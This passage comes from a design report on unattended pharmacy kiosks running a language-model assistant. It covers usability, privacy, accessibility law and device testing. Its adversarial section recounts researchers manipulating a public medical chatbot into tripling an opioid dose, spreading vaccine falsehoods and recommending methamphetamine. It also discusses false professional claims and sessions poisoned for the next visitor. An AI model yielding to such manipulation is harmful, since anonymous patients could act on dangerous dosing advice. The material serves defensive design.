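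Session times are better documented for kiosks that take measurements. *Vital signs-based healthcare kiosks for screening chronic and infectious diseases* (Bhutani, Alian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies of kiosks that measure vital signs such as blood pressure and pulse. Thirteen of the studies reported how long people took, and kiosks with more sensors mostly took longer. A triage kiosk that combined sensors with a questionnaire took about six minutes, roughly as long as manual triage.

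Bhutani and colleagues summarise a study in which Pacheco and colleagues tested a self-service kiosk meant to relieve a crowded emergency department. Although 80% of participants agreed that it was easy to use, people aged 18 to 29 with a university education finished faster than average. A kiosk that its young developers find quick may therefore be slow for many of the people who need it.

Training helps older users, at least at first, but visitors to an unattended kiosk get none. Maramba and colleagues describe a study in which Resnick and colleagues had research staff teach residents of a retirement community to use a monitoring kiosk. Afterwards, 81% called it easy to use and 98% would have recommended it, but use still declined over time.

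In the New York study of pharmacy kiosks, kiosk users were less likely than app users to have technical difficulties, though only 238 of the 1,996 remote consultations took place at a kiosk. A kiosk's operator has already set up the camera, the microphone and the connection.

### Placement, helpers and kiosks that closed

The NHS kiosks of 2001 were used an average of 12 times a day, and a fifth were used fewer than four times. Jones interviewed 1,666 people as they left buildings that had a kiosk. A third had noticed it and 6% had used it. The main reason people gave for not using it was that they didn't know what it was. A sign that reads "Ask about symptoms, medicines and local services" would help, but regulators may also treat it as evidence of what the operator intends the machine for.

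People need to notice a kiosk, but they don't want to be watched while using it. Jones found that kiosks in the back rooms of pharmacies got hardly any use. At the front of a waiting room, people felt observed and worried about missing their appointment. In another survey he cites, 47% of non-users disliked the idea of a kiosk in a doctor's surgery because it was too public. Kiosks in busy supermarkets did better, though people kept their sessions short. In the pharmacy entrance, the cabinet could be visible from the street with its screen facing a side wall.

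People used kiosks more when health workers promoted them and were on hand to help, even where the kiosk was supposed to work alone. A kiosk that screened for urinary infections succeeded in an urgent care clinic but failed in an emergency department, where the researchers hadn't involved the triage nurses and the fixed questions couldn't adapt to a busy room. The pharmacist can't help at midnight, but could show customers the kiosk during the day, so that some who come at night have used it before.

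Many projects ended because of money and upkeep. Jones suggests calculating the cost per use. A kiosk that costs £3,000 a year and is used 12 times a day costs nearly 70p per use, while Healthpoint's users in the 1990s valued each use at about 20p. HealthSpot, an American company, raised about $46.7 million for video consultation booths and closed in December 2015. Analysts blamed several factors, including expensive proprietary software and a requirement to book in advance.

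A project in three English cities translated health information into five languages for touchscreens. When the project ended, there was no money for updates, so staff planned to withdraw the material once it went out of date. A language model that answers from approved pages would go on quoting outdated ones fluently. Each page in the kiosk's library should therefore have an expiry date, after which the software stops using it.

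### A language model beside reception nurses

The closest thing to a trial of a kiosk assistant took place at a staffed desk. *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024) tested a chatbot at hospital reception in China, where nurses handle almost a case a minute, according to Yale Scientific's *Introducing Your New Receptionist*. The researchers built the chatbot from about 35,000 conversations recorded at ten reception sites. About 43% of the conversations were administrative, such as where to have a blood test, and a third were about which department to visit. The chatbot dates from the time of GPT-3.5, so the trial is mainly of historical interest as a test of the model, but it is still a useful record of what the nurses did.

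A nurse and the chatbot together handled 1,080 cases, and a nurse alone handled 1,084. Patients and staff had to repeat questions and answers in 3.2% of the assisted cases, compared with 14.4% of the nurse-only cases. Negative emotion appeared in 2.4% of the assisted cases and 7.8% of the nurse-only cases. Assisted replies also scored higher for completeness and empathy, but accuracy and safety did not differ significantly.

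Erping Long, who led the project, told Yale Scientific that the technology can completely handle 95% of responses. At a kiosk with 12 uses a day, the other 5% would be about four visitors a week. The hospital had a nurse to handle these cases and an alert system to flag them for her. The alert system caught 85% of the cases it should have flagged, with a confidence interval from 70% to 94%.

The published examples show what else the nurses contributed. A parent said that a coughing child was now wheezing and had suddenly complained of difficulty breathing. The chatbot gave directions to the paediatric department on the third floor and mentioned the emergency department only near the end. The nurse sent them straight to the emergency department and told the staff there to expect them. When another patient asked the way to Building 1, the chatbot described a route, but the nurse said they were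 already in it. One nurse recognised someone who had asked about admission earlier, and another checked a patient's papers to find out when he had to stop eating before a gastroscopy.

An unattended kiosk has nobody to notice a wheeze, remember a face, read a prescription or phone ahead. The operator can supply the local knowledge, which is worth the effort. When the researchers removed site-specific information from the chatbot in a separate test, its average accuracy score fell from 4.18 to 1.98 out of 5 and its safety score fell from 4.13 to 3.16.

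People may need less help when the task is narrow. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot alone, use it with staff support, or go without it before seeing a specialist. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. Patients who used it alone had equivalent outcomes to those with support, including consultation length and how easy they found it to communicate. They spent about 3.5 minutes on it, according to *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*.

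This is good evidence that ordinary patients can work through a language model's questions unaided, but much weaker evidence that they would be safe afterwards. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that the trial measured process and experience, not diagnostic accuracy or adverse events. A specialist also saw every patient and could catch whatever the chatbot missed.

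### Talking to the kiosk

Speech could help visitors who have trouble typing or reading. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 people aged 65 to 80 talked to an assistant about their mood, memory, exercise and social life over three days. They held 473 conversations, which averaged 19 turns and six minutes. Their average ratings were 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness, but only 3.2 to 3.4 for ease of use.

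The people who gave those ratings used a tablet at home. Nearly all had smartphones, and 89% had already used a chatbot. A first-time user standing at a kiosk in a draughty doorway would probably find the assistant harder to use.

Viranda and colleagues had the software wait for three seconds of silence before it treated a turn as finished, because older people may speak more slowly and pause for longer. They didn't compare this with a shorter wait, but it's a reasonable starting point. But at a kiosk, other people's voices could prevent the software from detecting silence or add a stranger's words to the question. A telephone handset reduces both problems because its microphone is close to the visitor's mouth. It also keeps the reply private, and lifting and replacing it can mark the start and end of a session, as Jones notes of earlier kiosks.

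A handset doesn't stop bystanders from hearing what the visitor says, so the kiosk should let people listen through the handset and answer by touch. The teenager could hear the options for emergency contraception without having to ask aloud. Loudspeakers should stay off except in emergencies where a bystander could help.

The study also gives a reason to keep conversations short. Even in coherent conversations, the assistant often skipped things the researchers required. In the sessions on exercise, it delivered only about 54% of the required components. It also strayed from its instructions more often as those sessions went on, from 3% of its turns at the start to 38% a little past the middle, although the labels behind these two figures were less reliable. The study used GPT-4o, an older model, but the results are another reason to have ordinary software keep track of the required questions.

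### Rules for the screen

Few of these findings come from language models at kiosks, so most of the rules below are inferences.

| Rule | Basis | Tested with a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one question per screen, before giving an answer | A talking touchscreen for people with varied literacy presented one item at a time. In Sayres and colleagues' study, people answered when questions came first | Partly, with ten people and no kiosk |
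| Keep a reply to about 60 words | Short sessions at kiosks in busy places | No |
| Never require scrolling | Jones's view that older users need simple screens and few touches | No |
| Offer buttons first, with typing and speech as alternatives | More people finished Infermedica's questionnaire than its chatbot | Partly, because users chose the version |
| Keep "Back" and "Talk to a person" visible in the same place | People used kiosks more where staff could help | No |
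| Give the model checked local information | *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* | Yes, in a hospital |
| Wait about three seconds before ending a spoken turn | Viranda and colleagues | Used, but not compared with other settings |

If an answer doesn't fit on one screen, a "Next" button is easier to notice than a scroll bar. Anything the visitor must not miss belongs on the first screen, because some visitors won't press the button. The 60-word limit is a guess that an operator can adjust after watching people use the kiosk.

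The "Back" button needs more care than it would on a website. Suppose the mother enters that her child is three, then goes back and changes the age to five. If the software only changes the screen, the next message to the model will contain both ages. The software also has to delete the old answer from the conversation history, along with any advice based on it.

### When visitors measure themselves

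A working blood pressure cuff can give a wrong number if the visitor uses it badly. Wrapping it over a sleeve, letting the arm hang, crossing the legs, talking, or starting the measurement right after hurrying in can raise the reading, as can a cuff that is too small. A finger sensor for blood oxygen may be inaccurate if the finger is cold or moving, and it can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. A nurse would correct or allow for most of these problems.

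The equipment can also be inaccurate. Only four of the 36 studies that Bhutani and colleagues reviewed mentioned calibration, and only one had calibrated sensors where people would use them. In a trial with 510 participants, single blood pressure readings from a pharmacy kiosk averaged 5 mmHg higher for the upper number and 9.5 mmHg higher for the lower than readings from a cuff that participants wore during the day. Bhutani and colleagues note that this is within the American Heart Association's limits. But clinicians commonly allow for a difference of only about 5 mmHg between the two kinds of reading, so the lower number could still cause many false alarms. Some people's readings were also much further out than the average.

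The kiosk should have a seat with a back and an armrest at the right height. Pictures can show the visitor one step at a time, starting with five minutes' rest. Ordinary software should then check the reading before the model explains anything:

- **If the visitor has red flags, the reading changes nothing.** The man with the tight chest still needs an ambulance if the cuff shows 125/80.
- **If the reading is alarming, ask about symptoms before repeating it.** For a reading of 190/125, these include chest pain, breathlessness, weakness on one side, confusion, and trouble seeing or speaking. "Yes" or "not sure" to any of them should lead to the emergency screen. If the visitor answers "no" to all of them, they can rest for five minutes and try again. If the second reading is also above about 180/120, the assistant should defer to a nurse line or clinician that day. During pregnancy, much lower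 readings can be urgent, so the software needs a separate limit.
- **If the reading is impossible, don't display it.** The lower number can't be higher than the upper one, for example. The screen can say that the cuff didn't get a reliable reading, ask how the visitor feels, and offer one more attempt.

A surprisingly low blood pressure reading is hard to judge because either a loose cuff or serious bleeding can cause it. The assistant should ask about faintness and bleeding before it suggests a problem with the cuff. If several visitors in a row get impossible readings, the software should switch the cuff off and alert the operator.

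Many people don't follow up a worrying result. GlobeChek, an eye-screening kiosk, advised 133 of its 326 users to see an ophthalmologist. Only 71 went, and doctors confirmed a problem in 33 of those 71. So after a high reading, the assistant should say where and when the visitor can get it checked.

The cuff can also carry germs from one visitor to the next. Bhutani and colleagues found one study that dealt with cleaning, in which a staff member wiped the kiosk between patients. An unattended kiosk needs wipes within reach and a cleaning schedule. An operator who can't provide these should probably leave out the cuff.

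### What the next person can see, hear or inherit

A visitor waiting behind someone at the kiosk can learn about that person's health without meaning to. Maramba and colleagues report such concerns about check-in screens, and suggest that the screens show only the appointment time, the clinician and the room. The assistant can keep sensitive words out of large headings. For example, the teenager's page could be headed "Your options", with the details in ordinary type. A privacy filter blocks the view from the side but not from directly behind, so the operator should also mark a waiting line on the floor.

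People often use kiosks together. One Healthpoint had about 60 uses a day by 116 people. Two friends might each ask about their own symptoms without ending the session in between, and the model would then treat both sets of symptoms as one patient's. Whenever a new question might concern someone else, the software should ask, "Is this about the same person?" If the answer is no, the model should start again with an empty history.

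A "Finish and clear" button should always be visible, but many visitors will walk away without pressing it. A short time-out protects their privacy but cuts off people who read or move slowly. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites, offer a useful minimum. In most cases, they require a warning before time runs out and at least 20 seconds to ask for more time with a simple action, which the user must be able to do at least ten times.

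The time limit should also depend on how much there is to read. Someone who reads 60 words a minute needs a minute for a 60-word reply. The software could allow one second per word plus 30 seconds to think, which makes 90 seconds for that reply. It could then cover the conversation with a neutral page that has the question "Are you still using this?" and two equally large buttons, "Yes, continue" and "No, I'm new here". If nobody presses either within 30 seconds, the session ends. A sensor that detects the visitor leaving could bring up this page immediately. These times need testing with older and disabled people.

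An emergency instruction has to stay up for longer than this, but the software can still remove the conversation that led to it.

Besides clearing the screen, the software must delete the conversation history, any recorded speech, the last cuff reading, words the on-screen keyboard has learned, and unfinished print jobs. The company that runs the model may keep its own copy of each message, so the kiosk operator needs a contract that prevents this.

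### Paper, text messages and stored records

The mother would benefit from a printed slip with the words "No more paracetamol before 3 am", but printers have a poor record at kiosks. An informant in Surrey told Jones that refitting the paper roll was a "nightmare", and that the machine was both little used and misused until the hospital got rid of it. A visitor may also leave a slip behind. If the kiosk has a printer, the slip should give the time and the action but no name, and should mention a medical condition only if the instruction makes no sense without it.

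A text message needs no paper, but visitors give up their anonymity by entering a phone number, and someone else may read the message. A QR code is better if it opens a general page and its link contains nothing about the session. Visitors without a smartphone still need a printed slip, or one short line in large type that they can copy down.

By default, the operator should store the number of sessions, early endings and escalations, along with counts of broad topics, but not the conversations themselves. Even counts can identify someone. If the log shows one question about emergency contraception at 11.40 pm on Tuesday, anyone with the footage from the entrance camera can work out who asked it. Storing weekly totals avoids this, and the operator can also combine rare topics.

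Keeping full conversations would help the operator find dangerous answers, but visitors can be identifiable even after their names are removed. A visitor in a small town who mentions her job and her twins has probably identified herself. An operator who needs transcripts should tell visitors before they type, let them decline, restrict who can read the transcripts and delete them after a short fixed period. Voice recordings are harder to justify. A kiosk can process speech in memory without storing the audio, as Viranda and colleagues' assistant did. Their participants rated their comfort with the use or sharing of voice recordings at an average of 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.9 for basic facts such as age.

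### Accessibility and privacy law

None of the 36 studies in Bhutani and colleagues' review mentioned following accessibility standards. Three gave the kiosk's dimensions, and only one of those designs met the standards. The accessibility rules that apply depend on the country, who runs the kiosk and sometimes who pays for it.

| Rule | In force since | What it means for a health kiosk |
|---|---|---|
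| Americans with Disabilities Act, 2010 design standards | March 2012 for new construction | Controls must be within reach of a wheelchair user. The detailed speech and braille requirements cover cash and ticket machines, but are a good model |
| US health department rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act | July 2024 | Organisations that receive the department's funding must not exclude disabled people from services they provide through kiosks |
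| European Accessibility Act | June 2025 | Covers payment terminals and some information terminals. A kiosk that only gives health information may fall outside it |
| UK Equality Act | October 2010 | Service providers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people in Great Britain |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | April 2003 for most organisations | Usually applies to a pharmacy or clinic and its contractors, but not to a library that runs its own kiosk |
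| Washington State's My Health My Data Act | March 2024 for most businesses | Restricts the collection and sharing of health data that HIPAA does not cover |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 in the EU, with a UK version since 2021 | Gives health data extra protection and requires operators to collect and keep no more than they need |

GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous information, but a phone number, a recognisable voice and a conversation that identifies the visitor are all personal data. The easiest way to comply with most of the privacy rules is not to keep such data.

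Bhutani and colleagues recommend a Canadian guide to self-service kiosks for the hardware and the middle level (AA) of WCAG 2.1 for the software. WCAG 2.2 came out in October 2023, so a new kiosk should aim for that version. The European standard EN 301 549 also covers hardware, and its 2021 version adds requirements such as enlargeable text. The kiosk needs speech output through the handset or a headphone socket, because a blind visitor can't use a touchscreen without it. The emergency button needs a shape that people can find by touch.

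Standards don't cover everything people do at a kiosk. A kiosk developer quoted in Jones's review noticed that older people lean on the touchscreen because it is steadier than their walking stick. On a health kiosk, a leaning hand could change an answer or call an ambulance, so the cabinet should have a handrail and somewhere to put the stick.

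## How adversarial visitors change the requirements

Anyone who opens the pharmacy's outer door can use the kiosk, including people who mean to misuse it. An adversarial visitor is someone who tries to misuse the assistant's functions, harm another visitor or make the assistant break its rules. A man who says he is a nurse and asks for opioid doses may be one, or he may be telling the truth. The assistant can't find out which, so it needs rules that give an acceptable result in both cases.

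### What adversarial visitors want

Nobody seems to have studied how people attack unattended health kiosks, so the six aims below are inferences from what such a kiosk can do.

| Aim | What it could look like | Who could suffer | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | Friends coax the assistant into absurd advice and film it | People who see the clip and believe it | An output filter and short, factual replies |
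| Dangerous information | Someone asks how to poison a relative | The relative | Refusal, with a way to reach help |
| Medicines | Someone wants a prescription, or a printed note that might persuade a pharmacist | The visitor, and anyone who buys the medicine from them | No ability to prescribe, dispense or print free text |
| Another visitor's data | Someone asks what the last person typed | The last person | No stored conversation to retrieve |
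| A false alarm | Someone presses the call button and runs off | Whoever needs the ambulance | A person who answers the call and judges it |
| Harm to the next visitor | Someone leaves false advice on the screen | A stranger who trusts the kiosk | A clean start for every session |

The most common aim of adversarial visitors is probably amusement, and the rarest is harming the next visitor. That rare aim should worry a kiosk operator more than it worries me on a phone.

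If a visitor tricks a kiosk's assistant into tripling a dose and then walks away, a stranger may mistake the result for the pharmacy's advice. The same trick on the visitor's own phone would mostly mislead the visitor.

### What anonymity removes and a public place adds

An anonymous kiosk can't suspend people who abuse it, cap the number of questions each person asks, or compare tonight's request with last month's, as a website with accounts can. A man who fails to get what he wants on Monday can return on Tuesday with a different story, and the assistant will treat him as a new visitor. The operator can't ban him without switching the machine off for everyone else.

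An unattended kiosk also faces physical risks. Someone could cover the helpline number with a sticker showing another one, block the microphone or damage the call button. Groups of friends may encourage each other to misuse it. A prankster could also misuse the kiosk's telephone line or set off its alarm, which isn't possible with an ordinary chatbot.

A kiosk is harder to attack in bulk than a website. The attacker has to turn up in person and type at human speed, perhaps in view of a camera. An operator who puts the same assistant on the web gives up much of this advantage, because attackers can then practise on it at home.

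### A prescription chatbot in Utah

A case in Utah shows why two assistants from the same company can need different limits. Doctronic, a start-up, offers a free chatbot that answers health questions without asking for a name. In Utah it also runs a service that renews prescriptions, a task the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a limited trial. It signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot the following January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

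The AI in Utah's pilot may renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a legally restricted drug, such as a strong opioid). The pilot began with about 190 common medicines (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*).

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients must pass several checks before the AI considers their request. An outside service confirms their identity. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and software checks that the name matches. Doctronic also looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent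 changes in health, and passes complex or contradictory cases to a doctor.

The agreement has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors review all of them afterwards. In the third, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The agreement doesn't cover Doctronic's public chatbot, which gets no exemption from any law.

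### What researchers got the public chatbot to say

In January 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried out the public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that they got it to spread false claims about vaccines, triple a dose of the opioid painkiller OxyContin and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy told Axios that the chatbot maker's systems were among the easiest he had broken.

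Mindgard says it reported the problem on 23 January and received an automated message two days later that the matter was resolved. It wrote again that the flaws remained, and Doctronic's support system closed that ticket too. A kiosk operator needs a person to read reports of security flaws.

Doctronic and the state replied that the researchers had tested the public chatbot, not the renewal service. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Axios that its programmes exclude controlled substances "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note". On its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged potential vulnerabilities but concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

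This defence works well for the renewal service, which can't renew OxyContin whatever the chatbot writes. In the first phase, a doctor would also see the request. The defence is weak for the public chatbot, which is much more like a health kiosk because both serve anonymous people and nobody checks the replies before people read them.

Matching clinicians in a structured evaluation is different from withstanding manipulation, as The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) points out. In a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the treatment plan from Doctronic's AI matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the AI can resist manipulation. Random checks would help only a little. If doctors review one renewal in ten, about nine in ten manipulated renewals will reach the pharmacy without a doctor's review.

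### Doctors' objections and the state of the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, because a patient may have developed side effects or started a medicine that interacts with the one being renewed. The state refused the next day, saying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

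The AMA's chief executive also objected to clinical decisions without a doctor's oversight. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. It argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the system is safe to use without human review. It also warned that clinicians may trust such software too readily.

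These objections mostly concern honest patients whose health has changed, rather than people trying to deceive the system. The state accepts part of the argument. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed facts that pharmacy records don't reliably contain, including recent blood tests, new diagnoses and pregnancy. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records. A kiosk has even less information because it also lacks the pharmacy records.

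An operator can't infer much about anonymous visitors from Utah's early results, because doctors were checking every renewal and the patients had confirmed their identities. Those results are fairly reassuring. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the AI generally erred towards caution.

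In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though Doctronic expected to automate the process fully before long, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state has also changed the agreement. Before Doctronic can leave the first phase, doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first term ran until October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state extended it. That month, the state approved three more health pilots under its wider programme (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

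### Why most suspects are honest

An operator might try to avoid these problems by detecting adversarial visitors and restricting what they can do. In a hypothetical example, 1% of 10,000 visitors are adversarial, and a fairly good detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
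| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people the detector flags, 495 (about 85%) are honest, because honest visitors outnumber adversarial ones by 99 to 1. For even half of the flagged visitors to be adversarial, the detector would have to cut its false flags from 5% of honest visitors to about 0.9%.

The operator therefore shouldn't punish people for being flagged. If flagged visitors lost access to the call button, and 1% of the honest ones had an emergency, about five people in danger couldn't use it to call for help.

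The detector in the example can still be useful, because a flagged visitor is about 15 times as likely as the average visitor to be adversarial. That can justify a precaution that barely inconveniences honest visitors. The software could switch from answers the model composes to fixed, approved ones, so an honest visitor would still get help, perhaps in slightly stiffer language. The kiosk shouldn't display a warning or an accusation.

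The result also depends on the share of visitors who are adversarial. If it were 10%, perhaps late on a Saturday night, two-thirds of flagged visitors would be adversarial. Besides the ten people the detector misses, others could get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of escaping at least once. The kiosk must therefore be reasonably safe even when the detector fails.

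### Claims that nobody can check

The Utah service verifies a patient's identity and prescription before it acts. A kiosk can't do this, so a visitor's claims, including those about jobs, prescriptions or permission from the operator, should never get them anything that the assistant would withhold from other people. A real engineer who needs more access can use a separate maintenance login.

The assistant still has to rely on some unverified facts, such as the age the mother gives, which it uses to choose a line from the paracetamol table. This is acceptable because the whole table is on the package, so someone who lies about a child's age only sees another line of a public label. The assistant can use what a visitor says to choose among answers that the operator would show to anyone, but not to go beyond those answers.

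The assistant should believe visitors' claims that call for more caution, such as being pregnant, allergic to a medicine or 12 years old. Believing a false claim of this kind usually does little harm, but ignoring a true one could be dangerous.

### Limits on what the system can do

A determined visitor may get the model to disregard a prohibition in its system prompt, so it is safer to remove the ability to do what is forbidden. The call function should dial only numbers that the operator has entered, and the printer should fill in approved templates. The model should be able to read the library but not edit it, and should have no connection to the pharmacy's customer records or stock. If the kiosk can't text numbers that visitors type in, nobody can use it to harass someone by text.

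These limits wouldn't have prevented Mindgard's results, which were all text. A model may have learned about opioids in training even if the kiosk's library never mentions them. Ordinary software should also block any reply that contains a dose, unless that dose appears on the approved page for the question. This check reduces the risk, but it will miss some bad advice, such as "a few more won't hurt".

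The operator also needs a plan for when the limits fail. Utah's newer pilots for diagnosis and treatment must return to human review of every case after a critical failure. An unattended kiosk has no reviewers, but it can switch the model off and keep the approved pages and the call button working.

### A clean start for every visitor

Axios reported that a malicious user could influence Doctronic's medical summaries within a session. On a phone, the person who manipulated the session is normally the one who reads the result, but at a kiosk the next visitor could read it. Clearing the session between visitors therefore protects their safety as well as their privacy.

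Nothing one visitor does should affect the next visitor's session. The software should start each session with the original system prompt, an empty history and the standard home page. It should also reset the language, volume and text size, because a prankster could leave the kiosk silent or in a language the next visitor can't read. Visitors' corrections and ratings can go to a clinician but must not change the library or the model automatically.

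An attacker may leave a session open with false advice on the screen. The time-out will clear it, but the next visitor may arrive first, so every page of an ordinary conversation could carry the line "New here? Press to start again". An attacker may also put a sticker with a false phone number on the cabinet. Software can't remove it, so whoever opens the shop each morning should check the cabinet and compare the printed numbers with a list of the correct ones.

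### Abuse, lies and false alarms

A visitor may spend ten minutes insulting the assistant or inventing stories to get opioids, then type that he has swallowed a handful of pills. The assistant should escalate immediately, as it would for anyone else. The visitor may be lying, but people who misuse drugs are also at risk of overdose. Hostility can be a symptom too, since low blood sugar, a head injury or a severe infection can make a person confused and aggressive.

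The assistant can decline to answer insults, and the software can end an abusive conversation, but the call button must keep working. Similarly, patients in Utah's pilots can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and the state writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less.

Adversarial visitors make false alarms harder to prevent. If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless referral, as assumed earlier, connecting a call is worthwhile when at least one call in 51 is real. The kiosk should therefore keep connecting calls even if nine out of ten are pranks. A prank does even less harm if the call handler recognises it before sending an ambulance.

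A hinged cover that disabled visitors can lift easily would prevent accidental presses of the button. Typing false symptoms should bring up the emergency screen but not send an ambulance by itself. The operator can count false calls and discuss them with the ambulance service, which bears much of the cost. If false calls become frequent, moving the kiosk to a busier spot or paying for remote staff is better than disabling the button.

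### The nurse's request

The assistant should refuse to give opioid doses to a visitor who says he is a nurse. He might want the dose for himself or a friend, and a dose that suits a patient who takes opioids every day could stop the breathing of someone who doesn't. Even a real nurse might misremember the dose on the ward.

Although doses are in published references, refusing to give one keeps the kiosk from presenting a number as suitable for someone it has no information about. The refusal barely inconveniences a real nurse, who can check the prescription or the hospital's medicines guide, or ask the on-call pharmacist, when he gets to work. A registration number wouldn't change the answer, because the kiosk can't verify that it belongs to him.

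The refusal should still help the other people who might ask the same question:

> I can't give opioid doses here, whatever your job. At work, check your medicines guide or ask the pharmacist. If the medicine is yours, don't take more than the label says. The nurse line on this handset can help. Has anyone taken an opioid tonight and become hard to wake?
>
> Yes / No / Not sure

"Yes" or "Not sure" should bring up the emergency screen, with instructions for using naloxone if there is any nearby. "No" should return the visitor to the home page, where he can ask something else.

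### Honest visitors with unusual questions

A detector will wrongly flag some groups of honest visitors more often than others. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 honest visitors ask about illegal drugs, and the detector flags 60% of them. They would account for 120 of the 495 false flags. The other 9,700 honest visitors would receive 375, a rate of about 4%. An honest visitor who asks about drugs would then be about 15 times as likely as other honest visitors to be flagged.

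Many such questions have useful answers that are safe to give anyone. A visitor who asks about drinking after taking an opioid needs to know that the combination can stop someone's breathing. One who is about to use heroin again after a few weeks without it needs to know that a dose they once tolerated could now kill them. The assistant can give both answers without stating a dose or asking why the visitor wants to know. It can also explain where to get naloxone, clean needles or treatment.

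The same approach works for other questions that could look suspicious. A visitor who asks how long a sedative stays in the body may fear that someone drugged her drink. The assistant can explain that some drugs leave the body within hours, tell her where to get help and testing tonight, and ask whether she is safe. Someone who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous may be a worried parent or may be thinking of suicide. The assistant should ask whether anyone has taken too much, give the limit on the label and offer someone to talk to, without stating a lethal amount.

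Some honest people will still leave without the detail they wanted. For example, a person who injects drugs may have a practical question that a specialist would answer but a public kiosk shouldn't. The operator can reduce this problem by listing local drug services and their opening hours in the directory, and by asking people who use those services to review the assistant's wording before the kiosk opens.

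## How to test the assistant before and after installation

A test of the language model alone would miss faults in the rest of the pharmacy kiosk, which could fail the man with the tight chest even if the model is excellent. Speech recognition might transcribe "tight chest" as "tight vest", the red button might ring at the counter of a closed shop, or the session timer might clear the emergency screen while he is reading it.

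### Testing the kiosk as a whole

Small failure rates at each stage of an emergency can add up to a large one overall. The kiosk has to record the visitor's words correctly, detect the danger, show the right screen, present it in a form the visitor understands, and connect the call. If each of these five stages works 98% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all five work in 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of emergencies, so about one visitor in ten would not get through.

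The Oxford trial found a much larger gap between models tested alone and people using them. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 also considers an evaluation of the final device, configured as it will run (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The law firm WSGR explains that a model's benchmark scores are unlikely to establish that a device built on it is competent, because prompts, retrieval, filters and screen design all affect performance. Covington adds that the manufacturer has to do this evaluation, even if it buys the model from someone else.

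Makers of older medical software could test a representative sample of everything a user might enter. The FDA thinks a chatbot's range of inputs and outputs may be too large for that. It is considering an approach similar to how medicine assesses doctors, with a broad examination followed by observation in practice.

### The FDA's ten benchmark elements

The examination would consist of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a method for scoring the replies. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, lists ten elements that the FDA would choose from based on a device's purpose and risk. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to the pharmacy kiosk.

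| Element | A test at the kiosk |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | The visitor mentions a red flag only in the fourth message |
| Staying in scope | Someone argues for ten minutes that he needs an opioid dose |
| Uncertainty and deferral | The library has no page that answers the question |
| Clinical knowledge | A pregnant visitor asks about ibuprofen |
| Gathering information | "My stomach hurts", with everything else left out |
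| Numbers and measurements | A child's weight in pounds, or an impossible blood pressure |
| Communication | A visitor who reads little has to act on the reply |
| Robustness | The same case several times, reworded and in a different order |
| Performance across groups | Different accents, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Multi-step actions | The call function fails, and the assistant must notice |

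The FDA would measure both whether the assistant escalates and how long it takes. A tester could have the visitor complain of indigestion, mention pain in his arm in the third message, and then add that it was probably the curry. An assistant that shows the emergency screen after the sixth message has reached the right answer, but three messages after he mentioned the arm pain. The FDA also wants to test resistance to over-reassurance. The test also needs indigestion cases that clinicians would not send to hospital, to check whether the assistant escalates unnecessarily.

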